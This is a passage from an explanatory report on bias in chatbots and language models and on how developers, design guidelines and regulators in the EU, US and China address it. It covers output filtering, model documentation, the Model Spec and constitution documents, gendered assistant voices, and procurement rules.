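Output checks examine an answer after the model has drafted it. For a retrieval chatbot, Liu and colleagues note that developers can delete biased replies from the set it chooses from. With generated text, a classifier has to examine each draft, and the system then sends it, blocks it or has the model write another.

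Harmful answers may be so rare that even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose that 1,000 of a million answers contain a harmful stereotype, and that a classifier catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 900 harmful answers and 9,990 harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve flagged answers are harmless. Such classifiers are known to wrongly flag text that mentions transgender people or uses a dialect. If most of the wrongly flagged answers are of this kind, the classifier creates a new bias while reducing the old one.

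Checks on single answers also cannot detect unequal treatment. Advice to ask for £46,000 looks acceptable until someone compares it with the advice to Mark to ask for £48,000. A system could generate a second answer for a different name and compare the two before replying, but this would roughly double the computation, and random variation between answers would cause many false alarms.

A dialogue system can also generate several drafts and send the one that a reward model scores highest. Ghazaryan and Dönmez warn that a reward model that heavily penalizes stereotypes would tend to rank relevant drafts too low. They did not test this in conversations. If they are right, users would see fewer stereotypes but more irrelevant answers.

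### Which corrections last

A correction is of limited use if it disappears when someone rewords the question, trains the model further or releases a new version. Rewording the prompt was enough to remove InternLM2-7B's tendency to avoid stereotypes. Changing the pretraining data seems more promising, since Trhlik and colleagues succeeded with gender-swapped sentences in 2026. Word swapping gave poor results on Reddit, which is a reason to test the method again for each system, although the chatbots in that study were much simpler than today's models.

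OpenAI's name test found no increase in bias from GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking, which suggests that corrections made in post-training can last across several versions of a product. But OpenAI trains each new model to behave well, so it may be repeating the correction each time. If a model keeps stereotyped associations internally, further fine-tuning could also bring some of them back into its answers, especially if another company fine-tunes it without testing for bias.

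General safety training does not reliably correct particular biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested reward models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Four of the five leading models did worst on discrimination, where they scored the safe answer higher in 76% to 86% of pairs, compared with 90% to 96% for requests about hazardous information. Developers should therefore repeat counterfactual tests after every change to the model or its instructions. They should include groups that the correction did not target, and report answer quality for each group as well as the gap between groups.

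## What design guidelines ask of developers

Design guidelines are published statements of what developers should do when building a system. Some are legally binding, but committees, researchers and companies have also written voluntary ones, including several specifically for dialogue systems. Most of the dialogue-system guidelines appeared before ChatGPT, and they vary considerably in how precisely they address bias.

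### The French opinion

CNPEN, France's digital ethics committee, set out ten design principles in its opinion on conversational agents, adopted in September 2021. In the second, it asks developers to reduce language bias when they implement the algorithm, choose optimisation parameters, and select training and validation data. This applies to every module, so the speech recogniser in a voice assistant needs as much attention as the part that writes the replies.

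Validation data are the examples that developers use to compare versions of a system while they build it. A team that validates its speech recogniser only on adults will keep choosing the version that works best for adults, even if the training data include children.

The optimisation parameters determine what training rewards. CNPEN notes that developers often measure a chatbot's success by engagement, meaning how willing users are to continue the conversation. A chatbot trained this way might learn to insult users because people usually reply to insults. Cleaner data alone would not prevent this, because the training would still reward the insults. CNPEN says less about the algorithm, but one example is the rule for picking words, which can exaggerate a majority in the data.

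CNPEN also insists that developers measure bias with specific quantitative indicators, rather than merely claim that a system does not discriminate. It does not specify which indicators to use, although the choice can determine the result. The committee noticed this problem in the European Union's draft AI law, which did not say whether to test for equal opportunities, equal outcomes or something else.

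Suppose a recruitment chatbot screens 100 men and 100 women, and that 60 of the men and 40 of the women meet the requirements. If it invites exactly those people, every qualified applicant has the same chance, but 60% of the men and only 40% of the women get an interview. If it invites 50 of each, the interview rates are equal, but it rejects at least ten qualified men and may invite ten unqualified women. Each version is fair by only one of these two measures, and a developer could follow CNPEN's advice and still report only the more flattering figure.

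The committee also acknowledges that developers can only correct a bias they know about, and that "we may not know all the biases in advance". One of its examples is a recruitment chatbot that keeps learning from the people it interviews. Early candidates could be at a disadvantage simply because the system changed after their interviews. A test that compares men with women or older applicants with younger ones would probably not detect this. CNPEN's first design principle, that developers should evaluate their solutions in realistic conditions of use, helps a little because unexpected problems may appear there.

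CNPEN recommends that manufacturers exclude insults from the training data of chatbots that learn. Word lists are a poor way to do this, as the filtering of C4 showed. The committee also calls for research on detecting insults automatically, and a detector must be trained on examples of insults. The exclusion therefore makes sense only for the text used to train the chatbot to speak.

### Microsoft's ten guidelines

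Microsoft published ten guidelines for conversational AI in 2018, two years after it released the chatbot Tay. Packt Hub lists all ten, including "Ensure your bot treats people fairly". DevClass reports that developers should follow this guideline by systematically assessing their training data and the diversity of their own team.

Microsoft's *Ensure your bot treats people fairly*, a training page, gives more detailed advice. It advises developers to learn the lineage of their data, meaning where the data came from and how people changed them, and to monitor whether the data are representative and of good quality. It also recommends using bias detection tools as they become available. The page does not specify a measure of bias or how much bias should hold back a release, and Microsoft described the guidelines as a work in progress.

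The advice to build diverse teams is sensible, because people tend to notice failures that affect them. But a small team cannot represent millions of users, and its members may overlook the same things as everyone else. When Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers for diverse new characters, the workers still created three times as many men as women.

Microsoft also recommends that a bot stick to its purpose. A bot that takes pizza orders should avoid sensitive topics such as race, gender, religion and politics. Following this advice would have prevented some of Tay's worst tweets. But a developer who applies it crudely could build a bot that won't tell a customer whether the pepperoni is halal, a religious question that needs an answer. Avoiding a topic also does not remove prejudice about it. The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested judged speakers of African American English harshly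 even when the prompts never mentioned race.

### Fourteen principles and ten experts

Value-sensitive design identifies the people a technology affects and builds their values into its design from the start. In *Ethical Design of Conversational Agents*, Wambsganss, Höch and colleagues (2021) used this method to turn the general AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) into specific advice for chatbot designers. They reviewed 87 papers, interviewed eleven chatbot users and derived fourteen design principles.

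Three of the principles directly address bias. Designers should collect only the personal data that the task needs, so that irrelevant details cannot affect the result. They should check whether the training data is representative and whether it is biased. They should also make the chatbot usable for people of different ages and for speakers of different languages.

Ten experts, eight of them researchers, then rated each principle from 1 to 5. Checking the training data scored 4.6 for relevance and 4.4 for usefulness. Accessibility scored highest, at 4.9 and 4.8. Logging the system's actions so that people can retrace them scored only 3.3 for usefulness, because some experts thought users would feel watched. These ratings are opinions about the wording of the principles, and nobody built a chatbot that followed the principles to find out whether it was less biased.

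The reasons given for some of the principles concern how users perceive the chatbot. Wambsganss and colleagues want designers to check the training data "to make the user feel confident" in using the chatbot and sharing information. Another principle recommends an indicator in the chat window to signal that the chatbot complies with democratic and ethical values, which should increase perceived fairness. Such an indicator could reassure users without changing the chatbot's answers. Some of the experts similarly thought that certificates could be deceptive.

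The principles can also conflict. A company that collects no data on ethnicity or dialect has less to misuse, but will find it harder to notice if its speech recogniser fails one group three times as often as another. It could avoid this conflict by recruiting volunteers for a separate test and asking about their background, without collecting this data from ordinary users. In the interviews, users wanted equal treatment whatever their gender or race, but also thought older people should get more help, so a system may need to talk to people differently to achieve equal results.

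### Safety as resilience

Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) use the same method but give quite different advice in *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design*, presented at SIGDIAL, a conference on dialogue research. They concentrate on the decision to release a chatbot ("E2E" stands for end-to-end). They define safety as resilience, the ability of users, developers and technology together to anticipate new threats and changes in values. They reject defining it as the absence of risk, because nobody can check every possible reply beforehand, and views on what is offensive differ between cultures and change over time.

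Their framework has eight elements:

1. State the intended use, and check later whether it has drifted.
2. Describe the audience, including its languages and its familiarity with the technology.
3. Imagine the benefits and harms, and who would receive each.
4. Measure them where possible, for example in a trial with a small group that resembles the audience.
5. Consult outside experts and the communities concerned.
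6. Set rules for the release, such as access on request or release in stages.
7. Publish information about the model and its limits.
8. Collect reports of problems and use them to improve the model.

Bias can affect several of these. A chatbot trained mostly on English conversations may misjudge politeness in other languages. Adding "please" is usually enough in English, but Japanese speakers must consider social rank, and Arabic speakers may find "please" between close friends awkward or even rude. Bergman and colleagues cite research in which white men stood out for underestimating risks, so a consultation panel made up mostly of white men might approve a release that others would consider too dangerous. They also warn that safety classifiers can be biased against identity terms and African American English. Theirs is one of the few guidelines to treat corrective measures as a possible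 source of bias.

To handle conflicts between values, the guidelines point to a technique called "value dams and flows". A dam rules out any option that even a small share of people strongly oppose, and a flow favours options that many people value. In the example of the chatbot's dialect joke, 34 of 100 raters objected but were outvoted. If they objected strongly, a dam set at 25% would block the reply. However, someone still has to set the threshold, and a determined minority could also block replies that most people find useful, such as advice on contraception.

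The framework is theoretical, and Bergman and colleagues illustrate it with two invented cases, so there is no evidence yet that teams who use it release fairer chatbots. The reporting step is likely to miss people who give up on a chatbot that misunderstands them, since few of them will fill in a form about it, and a developer would need to look for them. Still, the idea of resilience suits bias better than a one-off check does, because a harmless word can become an insult, or the reverse, within the lifetime of a product.

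### A standard for algorithmic bias

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published IEEE 7003, its standard on algorithmic bias, in January 2025. The standard covers algorithmic systems in general and is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. Its central tool is a bias profile, a record that developers start early and update throughout the system's life. They use it to document who influences the system, whom it affects, how well the data represent those people, what risks of unfair bias remain and what the team decided to do about them. Developers also have to watch for drift, which occurs when the users or the world change so much that the original data no longer fit.

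For the assistant that advises nurses on pay, a profile might list nurses, their employers and patients as the people affected. It might also record that most of the forum posts came from London, that the assistant gave men and women different figures in a test, and that the team added examples to correct this. A year later, after a new national pay agreement, the team would have to check the figures again.

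IEEE 7003 is more systematic than Microsoft's advice and less tied to the moment of release than the SIGDIAL framework. But it standardizes a process and does not set a maximum gap between Maria's salary and Mark's. Two companies could both follow it and accept very different gaps, though an auditor could see which gap each had accepted and why.

### Documenting data and models

Much of this advice depends on written records. A developer who downloads a dataset cannot check whether it is representative without knowing who produced it. To provide such records, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets the same year, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019.

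| Document | Subject | What developers record about people |
|---|---|---|
| Data statement | A collection of text or speech | Age, gender, ethnicity, first language and social background of speakers and of annotators; the situation in which people spoke or wrote |
| Datasheet | Any dataset | Who collected the data and for what pay, whether people consented, which groups the data identify, and what cleaning removed |
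| Model card | A trained model | Intended users and uses, and test results broken down by group |

A data statement for OpenAssistant Conversations, for instance, would record that most of the contributors were young men. The collection would still be one-sided, but a developer who wants to build an assistant for retired people could see the problem before training, when it is still easy to add other conversations.

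Data statements work best for small collections whose makers know the contributors. Nobody can list the ages of all the people whose writing is in Common Crawl. A developer can describe such a corpus roughly by publishing its sources, its languages, and an estimate of what the filters removed from each dialect, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4. Describing annotators is much easier, since the developer or a contractor recruited them and can ask them for these details.

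Bergman and colleagues recommend that researchers who publish a model's parameters also publish a model card that includes the results of any investigation into harms. For a public demonstration, they prefer a few facts that ordinary users will read, such as who is responsible, what the chatbot is for, what could go wrong and how to complain.

Developers fill in these documents unevenly. In a 2024 study of about 32,000 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that developers described training most consistently and seldom completed the sections on evaluation and limitations, where one would expect to find test results for different groups. Openness has declined among the largest companies. Companies averaged 40 points out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from university researchers, in December 2025, down from 58 the year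 before, and were especially secretive about training data. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed both the criteria and the set of companies.

Records about raters are probably the weakest part. Saakyan and colleagues could use only eight safety datasets, a small number for a field that depends so heavily on raters' judgements. DICES, PRISM and Community Alignment show that collecting such information is feasible.

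Some developers do much better. The Apertus team published its whole data pipeline, so outsiders can find the weaknesses of its toxicity filter. OpenAI's system cards, a longer form of model card, regularly include the name test, but the results compare only male and female names. A developer can always complete the fairness section of such a card without mentioning race or dialect.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

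Companies that build assistants also publish documents on how their models should behave. These documents mainly affect post-training and testing, where developers need a standard for deciding which answer is better.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives three goals for deploying models: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. The last goal gives OpenAI a much stronger reason to prevent bias that people notice, such as a slur in a screenshot, than to look for a slightly lower salary suggestion that no user would recognise as unfair.

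Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec treated fairness and objectivity separately. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Uphold fairness" apart from the guidelines that developers or users can change, which include the default of taking an objective point of view. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, developers could override objectivity and neutrality, provided they did not use this to deceive people. A political party could therefore build a chatbot that argues for its programme, but it would not have the same permission to let the chatbot treat users of one ethnicity worse. This distinction is reasonable, since people can choose to talk to a partisan chatbot but are unlikely to choose to be discriminated against.

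On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. Fairness is not one of the five values. The closest is probably care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

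The new headings may matter less than they seem to. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Its main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. The hard cases are the important ones for bias. A model can easily learn to refuse a request for racist jokes, but it is harder to adapt an answer to someone's background without stereotyping them.

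A new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants. The difficulty is that using context can either improve an answer or make it discriminatory. If a user has mentioned working in Leeds, an assistant can use that fact to suggest a more accurate salary figure. But an assistant that guesses from the name "Maria" that the user would be happy with a lower salary is also using context, and it is discriminating. An assistant should be able to rely on facts that users have given about themselves and be much more reluctant to rely on guesses from a name or dialect.

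It would be hard for a model to check whether it was following even a clear rule against such guesses, because it has only Maria's question and can't compare its answer with the one Mark got. A behaviour document can set the standard, but developers have to compare conversations to find out whether the model meets it.

Developers also have to train the model to follow the standard they set. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its guidelines and is exploring other training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Publishing the standard is still useful because users and researchers can at least tell whether a one-sided answer breaks the company's rules or results from them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that public clarity about a model's behaviour matters for fairness as well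 as for safety.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, which it also uses to train its Claude models. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement, but it also sets a few fixed rules. 凤凰网 describes OpenAI's move towards values as an echo of this approach.

Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to regard Claude as fair and trustworthy. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and not volunteer opinions on contested political issues. It should also avoid false balance by stating well-established facts plainly, even when they are unwelcome to one side. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, but they cannot use it to discriminate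 illegally against their users.

Both companies treat political neutrality as a default that a business can change for a legitimate purpose, but do not let a business change most protections against unfair treatment of users. Both also leave the model to judge whether a question is open or settled, which is difficult. Political opponents can also disagree about whether a term is neutral, as with "undocumented" and "illegal" immigrants. A model learns what counts as neutral from its training text and from raters, so it may apply an even-handed rule in a way that one side finds slanted.

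### May an assistant have a female voice because users expect it?

The guidelines leave some conflicts open, and the best known is about the assistant's own gender. Siri and Alexa both launched in the United States with female voices. *I'd Blush if I Could*, a 2019 UNESCO report by Mark West and colleagues, takes its title from a reply Siri used to give to a sexist insult. It recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default.

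*Gender Bias and Conversational Agents* (Fossa and Sucameli, 2022) examines the ethics of bias alignment, its term for the usual practice of designing an agent to trigger the same social biases as a person doing the same job would. Suppose a company builds an assistant that gives advice on basic car repairs and finds that its customers associate mechanics with men. A low-pitched voice would then make the assistant seem more competent, even though its advice would be the same.

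One argument for letting designers match an agent's gender cues to users' stereotypes is that designers did not create the bias. On this view, they should not be blamed for reflecting society's attitudes, and changing those attitudes is not their job. Designers can point to studies in which people found agents with female cues kinder and more helpful, and those with male cues more assertive. The argument is strongest where users benefit. For example, if patients described embarrassing symptoms more readily to a female voice, a clinic that refused to use one would be putting a principle ahead of their health.

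Fossa and Sucameli reply that the comparison with a mirror works only if the influence runs in one direction. Their "feedback hypothesis" is that biases triggered by a machine also affect how its users treat other people. They imagine a firm where 80% of the senior staff are white men aged 55 to 65, who tend to think of secretaries as women. The firm gives its secretarial software a female persona, and the men's expectation grows stronger as they give it orders every day. Women at the firm then find it harder to become executives.

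They concede that they know of no hard evidence for the hypothesis, but they cite research on a female chatbot called Kathy, which received more swear words, sexual demands and comments on its appearance than a chatbot with a male avatar. That result shows that people bring their attitudes into conversations with machines, but not that these conversations affect how they treat other people. A proper test would randomly assign several thousand users a male or female voice and measure, some months later, how they treated or judged women in similar jobs.

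Some researchers would remove all gender cues, at least those that affect how people treat the machine. This rule is clear enough for a company to follow without judging each case, and it directs designers towards making the system competent instead of likeable. Fossa and Sucameli doubt that this is possible, because users may imagine a man as soon as the task is changing a tyre, whatever the voice sounds like. They also expect people to reject an agent that seems cold and artificial. The success of ChatGPT, which has neither a human name nor a body, suggests that they overestimated this risk for text. The objection is stronger for speech, because listeners readily hear a voice as male or female.

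Designers can also use gender cues to work against stereotypes, for example by giving secretarial software a male persona. If machines do shape attitudes, this could make people's attitudes fairer. But a private company would then be trying to improve its customers' morals, perhaps without their knowledge. Fossa and Sucameli are sympathetic to the idea, but would accept it only if the company were open about it, left users free to choose and confined itself to biases that society widely recognises as discriminatory.

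Fossa and Sucameli prefer to permit gender cues that do not spread a discriminatory picture of men and women. They would accept a female voice for an assistant in a women's sauna, but not Cyberella, an animated presenter with a short skirt and high heels. This approach keeps most of the practical benefits of gender cues, but it requires someone to judge every design. They leave open whether that should be a company's own ethics committee, which the public may not trust, or a central agency, which might slow the whole industry down.

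CNPEN's third recommendation avoids much of this judging. It is that developers set the default name, pronouns and voice of a chatbot for public use equitably whenever possible, and let people change them on a personal assistant at home. Developers could, for example, assign the first voice at random. About half of users would then start with a male assistant, and those who disliked the voice could switch. Because this takes so little effort, a company could reasonably do it without waiting for proof of the feedback hypothesis. Apple did something similar in 2021, when it stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in English and let users choose a voice during set-up. If most people choose a female voice, though, the association between women and assistance will remain.

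Developers also need to consider how the persona responds to harassment, which was part of UNESCO's criticism. Fossa and Sucameli cite its finding that Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Cortana almost never told users that harassing remarks were inappropriate. A joke in reply may suggest that the abuse is acceptable, and CNPEN rules out answering with an insult. A short, plain refusal avoids both problems and is appropriate whether the assistant's voice is male or female.

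## What laws and government purchasing rules require

Laws and contract terms are harder for developers to ignore than voluntary guidelines. The European Union, the United States and China have all adopted some that cover bias in dialogue systems, but "bias" means something different in each. EU law is mainly about discrimination against groups of people, while the American purchasing rules are mainly about political slant. The Chinese rules forbid discriminatory statements along with many other kinds of content.

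### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, but not an ordinary assistant that tells a nurse what salary to ask for. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital hiring staff, is called a deployer and has fewer duties.

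Article 10 covers the data that providers use for training, validation and testing. Providers have to:

- record where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned them
- make the data relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used
- examine the data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination
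- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases

The third duty applies especially to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. One example is a screening assistant that helps decide who is hired and then learns from the records of successful employees.

Article 10 sets no maximum gap between groups and, like the draft that CNPEN criticised, lets providers choose their own measure of fairness.

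None of these duties applies yet. Providers of screening software originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed in July, moved the deadline to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason is that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

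Even then, systems already on the market are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could start selling a screening assistant in November 2027 and not have to follow Article 10 for some time. How long will depend largely on whether supervisors treat a switch to a new language model as a significant change. Many companies make such a switch several times a year.

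### General-purpose models

Most assistants run on general-purpose models, for which the AI Act has separate rules. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation on the training data, including where the data came from, how they selected and filtered it, and what methods they used to detect "identifiable biases", where applicable. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025. The EU's AI Office can ask for the documentation, but providers do not have to publish it.

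A provider must keep records of its methods for detecting bias, but the duty in Article 10 of the EU AI Act to correct any bias found applies only to high-risk systems. The records could still help a regulator. For example, an entry on filtering could explain why a model's training data contains so little African American English.

### Testing for bias needs sensitive data

Suppose a company's screening assistant invites 300 of 1,000 applicants to an interview. The company cannot tell from the overall rate of 30% whether the assistant is biased. If 200 of the applicants belong to an ethnic minority and the assistant invites 36 of them, their rate is 18%, compared with 33% for everyone else. The company can calculate these two rates only if it knows which applicants belong to the minority.

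European data protection law generally forbids companies to process "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list, so it is legally easier to compare women with men than one ethnic group with another. This may be another reason why published tests so often cover only gender.

The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, so companies can rely on Article 4a to look for bias well before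 the high-risk duties begin.

Processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. Article 4a adds six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The company limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people, bound to confidentiality, have access, and the company documents that access.
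4. No other party receives or can access the data.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The company records why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

The first condition will often determine what a company can do. A company can test counterfactual pairs using invented applicants, and if this reveals the bias, it has little justification for using real applicants' ethnicity. But a test that changes only names will miss bias in an assistant that ignores names and marks down a dialect, or one that penalises a career gap more common in one group. Finding these biases may well require data on real applicants.

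Other conditions could hinder good testing. Companies must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, so they may have to ask a new group of people each time they repeat a test. The fourth condition seems to prevent a company from giving the data to independent researchers who want to check its results. That condition also makes the extension to deployers more important, because a hospital that holds its applicants' data can now run the test itself without sending the data to the software company.

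### What the data-protection authorities objected to

The *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) reviews the first draft of Article 4a. It comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Both bodies supported the extension in principle, because undetected bias can harm more people than the test itself does, but they wanted tighter limits.

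The authorities objected mainly that the draft had lowered the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems, and to "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. They asked for strict necessity throughout, and the final text requires it. They also wanted companies outside the high-risk group to use sensitive data only where the likely effects of bias were serious enough. The final text limits this use to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

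The EDPB and EDPS also asked for examples of systems outside the high-risk group that would justify such processing. The legislators added one to the law's preamble, a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. The authorities also found it unclear whether the draft allowed companies to look for bias or required them to. The final text states that companies outside the high-risk provisions have no obligation to do so. The developer of a general chatbot may therefore use data on ethnicity to check whether the chatbot serves every group equally well, but does not have to check.

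Even after these changes, *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, counts the processing of special-category data among the areas where the law weakens or complicates safeguards. The extension lets many more companies hold lists of people's ethnicity or religion. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many use the lists to correct bias.

### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality in the United States

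The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so the government has used its purchasing power. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register printed as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that developers have built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
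- Ideological neutrality. A model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The government argues that Americans increasingly rely on AI for information, and that social agendas built into a model make its answers less accurate. The order gives three examples without naming the products. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A third answered that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. At the signing, Trump spoke of "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according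 to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025).

Some evidence supports the concern about political slant. Sun Media's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites a *Washington Post* analysis of about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43% of the time and presented both sides 47% of the time, but never presented only the right-leaning side. OpenAI's own 2025 estimate of political bias was far lower. It covered different models and questions, but the large difference suggests the testers also disagree about what counts as biased.

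The order defines DEI broadly. Its definition includes discrimination by race or sex, which most researchers on bias also want to prevent. But it also lists "unconscious bias", "intersectionality" and "systemic racism", concepts that many of those researchers use to explain their findings. A correction they recommend could therefore count as bias under the order.

The ban on partisan judgments covers only intentional ones. A model that picked up an unplanned political leaning from its pretraining text does not break that rule, although it may still fail to be a neutral tool. The order also lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by being open about ideological judgments, for example by disclosing the system prompt (the model's standing instructions).

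### What vendors have to supply

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies the instructions they needed to apply these principles. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the document, usually known as M-26-04, on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. It repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

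Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. If an agency needs more assurance, it can also ask for:

- details of training steps that affect accuracy, and the system prompt
- the kinds of output that filters block
- results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics
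- any training that took place outside the United States
- any changes made to comply with another government's regulations

The required part is easy to meet. Large developers already publish most of these documents, and a vendor can supply all four without showing that its model is neutral. Bias test results are in the optional part, and the memorandum does not define a passing score. But Vought tells agencies to pay vendors only if they meet the relevant requirements. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, an agency can end the contract, and the executive order makes the vendor pay for removing the system.

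Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Unless the government renews it, the memorandum expires on 11 December 2027, nine days after the EU's duties for screening software begin.

### Three agencies

The Department of Energy issued its policy, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in May 2026, two months after the deadline. It implements the same two principles but defines bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes", which is much closer to the European idea. Contractors must test for demographic as well as ideological bias, correct serious problems at their own expense and check every year that the system still complies. Contracts for running the department's national laboratories are exempt for now.

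Under the department's contract clause, a system's default answers may not favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Taken literally, this rule conflicts with truth-seeking, because any accurate answer disfavours the views it contradicts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, wrote several versions of its clause. The first public draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), restored the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. It also let the government test a system at any time for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", without having to reveal the questions. Secret questions make it harder for a company to train its model for the test, but they also prevent the company from challenging a bad test, even when a contract depends on the result.

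GSA published a revision in June that again dropped the reference to diversity and listed ways a contractor might build in partisan judgments, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). The revision is one of the few American texts on neutrality that identify particular stages of development. Around the end of September, GSA put a clause into effect as a "deviation", a departure from the standard purchasing regulation. Will's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026) reports that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

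The Pentagon took longer to issue its guidance. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported its memo to purchasing officials on 23 October 2026, more than seven months after the deadline. M-26-04 exempts national security systems, so it does not apply to some of the Pentagon's most sensitive uses of AI.

### What critics say

Companies complain mainly that the rules are vague. The law firm blog Alston Privacy reports that industry criticised the first version of GSA's rules for lacking objective standards for unbiased AI. According to Sun Media, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called the draft rules difficult to implement. It argued that perfect accuracy is impossible because language models produce probable answers, and it wanted contractors to promise only commercially reasonable efforts.

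The point about accuracy is correct, but it does not justify having no measurable standard. A contract could require, for example, that a model treat opposing political requests alike in 95% of paired tests. A system that makes occasional mistakes could still meet that standard. The agencies and companies would also have to agree on the test questions, which is probably the harder part.

Vague terms also leave room for political pressure. Trump has called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company. Sun Media traces that attack to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions, a dispute unrelated to biased answers. Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and later said the company was no longer a threat to national security. A vendor in a similar dispute would be safer if the contract specified how the government measures neutrality.

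### Discriminatory content in China

China's rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. Article 4 requires providers to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health. The duty applies when providers design algorithms, select training data, build and improve models, and provide the service.

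Other articles of the Measures require providers to take effective steps to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Providers must also give annotators clear rules and training, and check samples of their labels. The European and American rules contain much less about annotators. However, the Measures also require content to uphold "core socialist values", so "objective" does not mean what an independent researcher would mean by it.

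The numbers come from a technical document, TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025. Neither is formally compulsory, but providers use them for the security assessment that many public services need before launch. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, nine of which are kinds of discrimination, and sets these thresholds:

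| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
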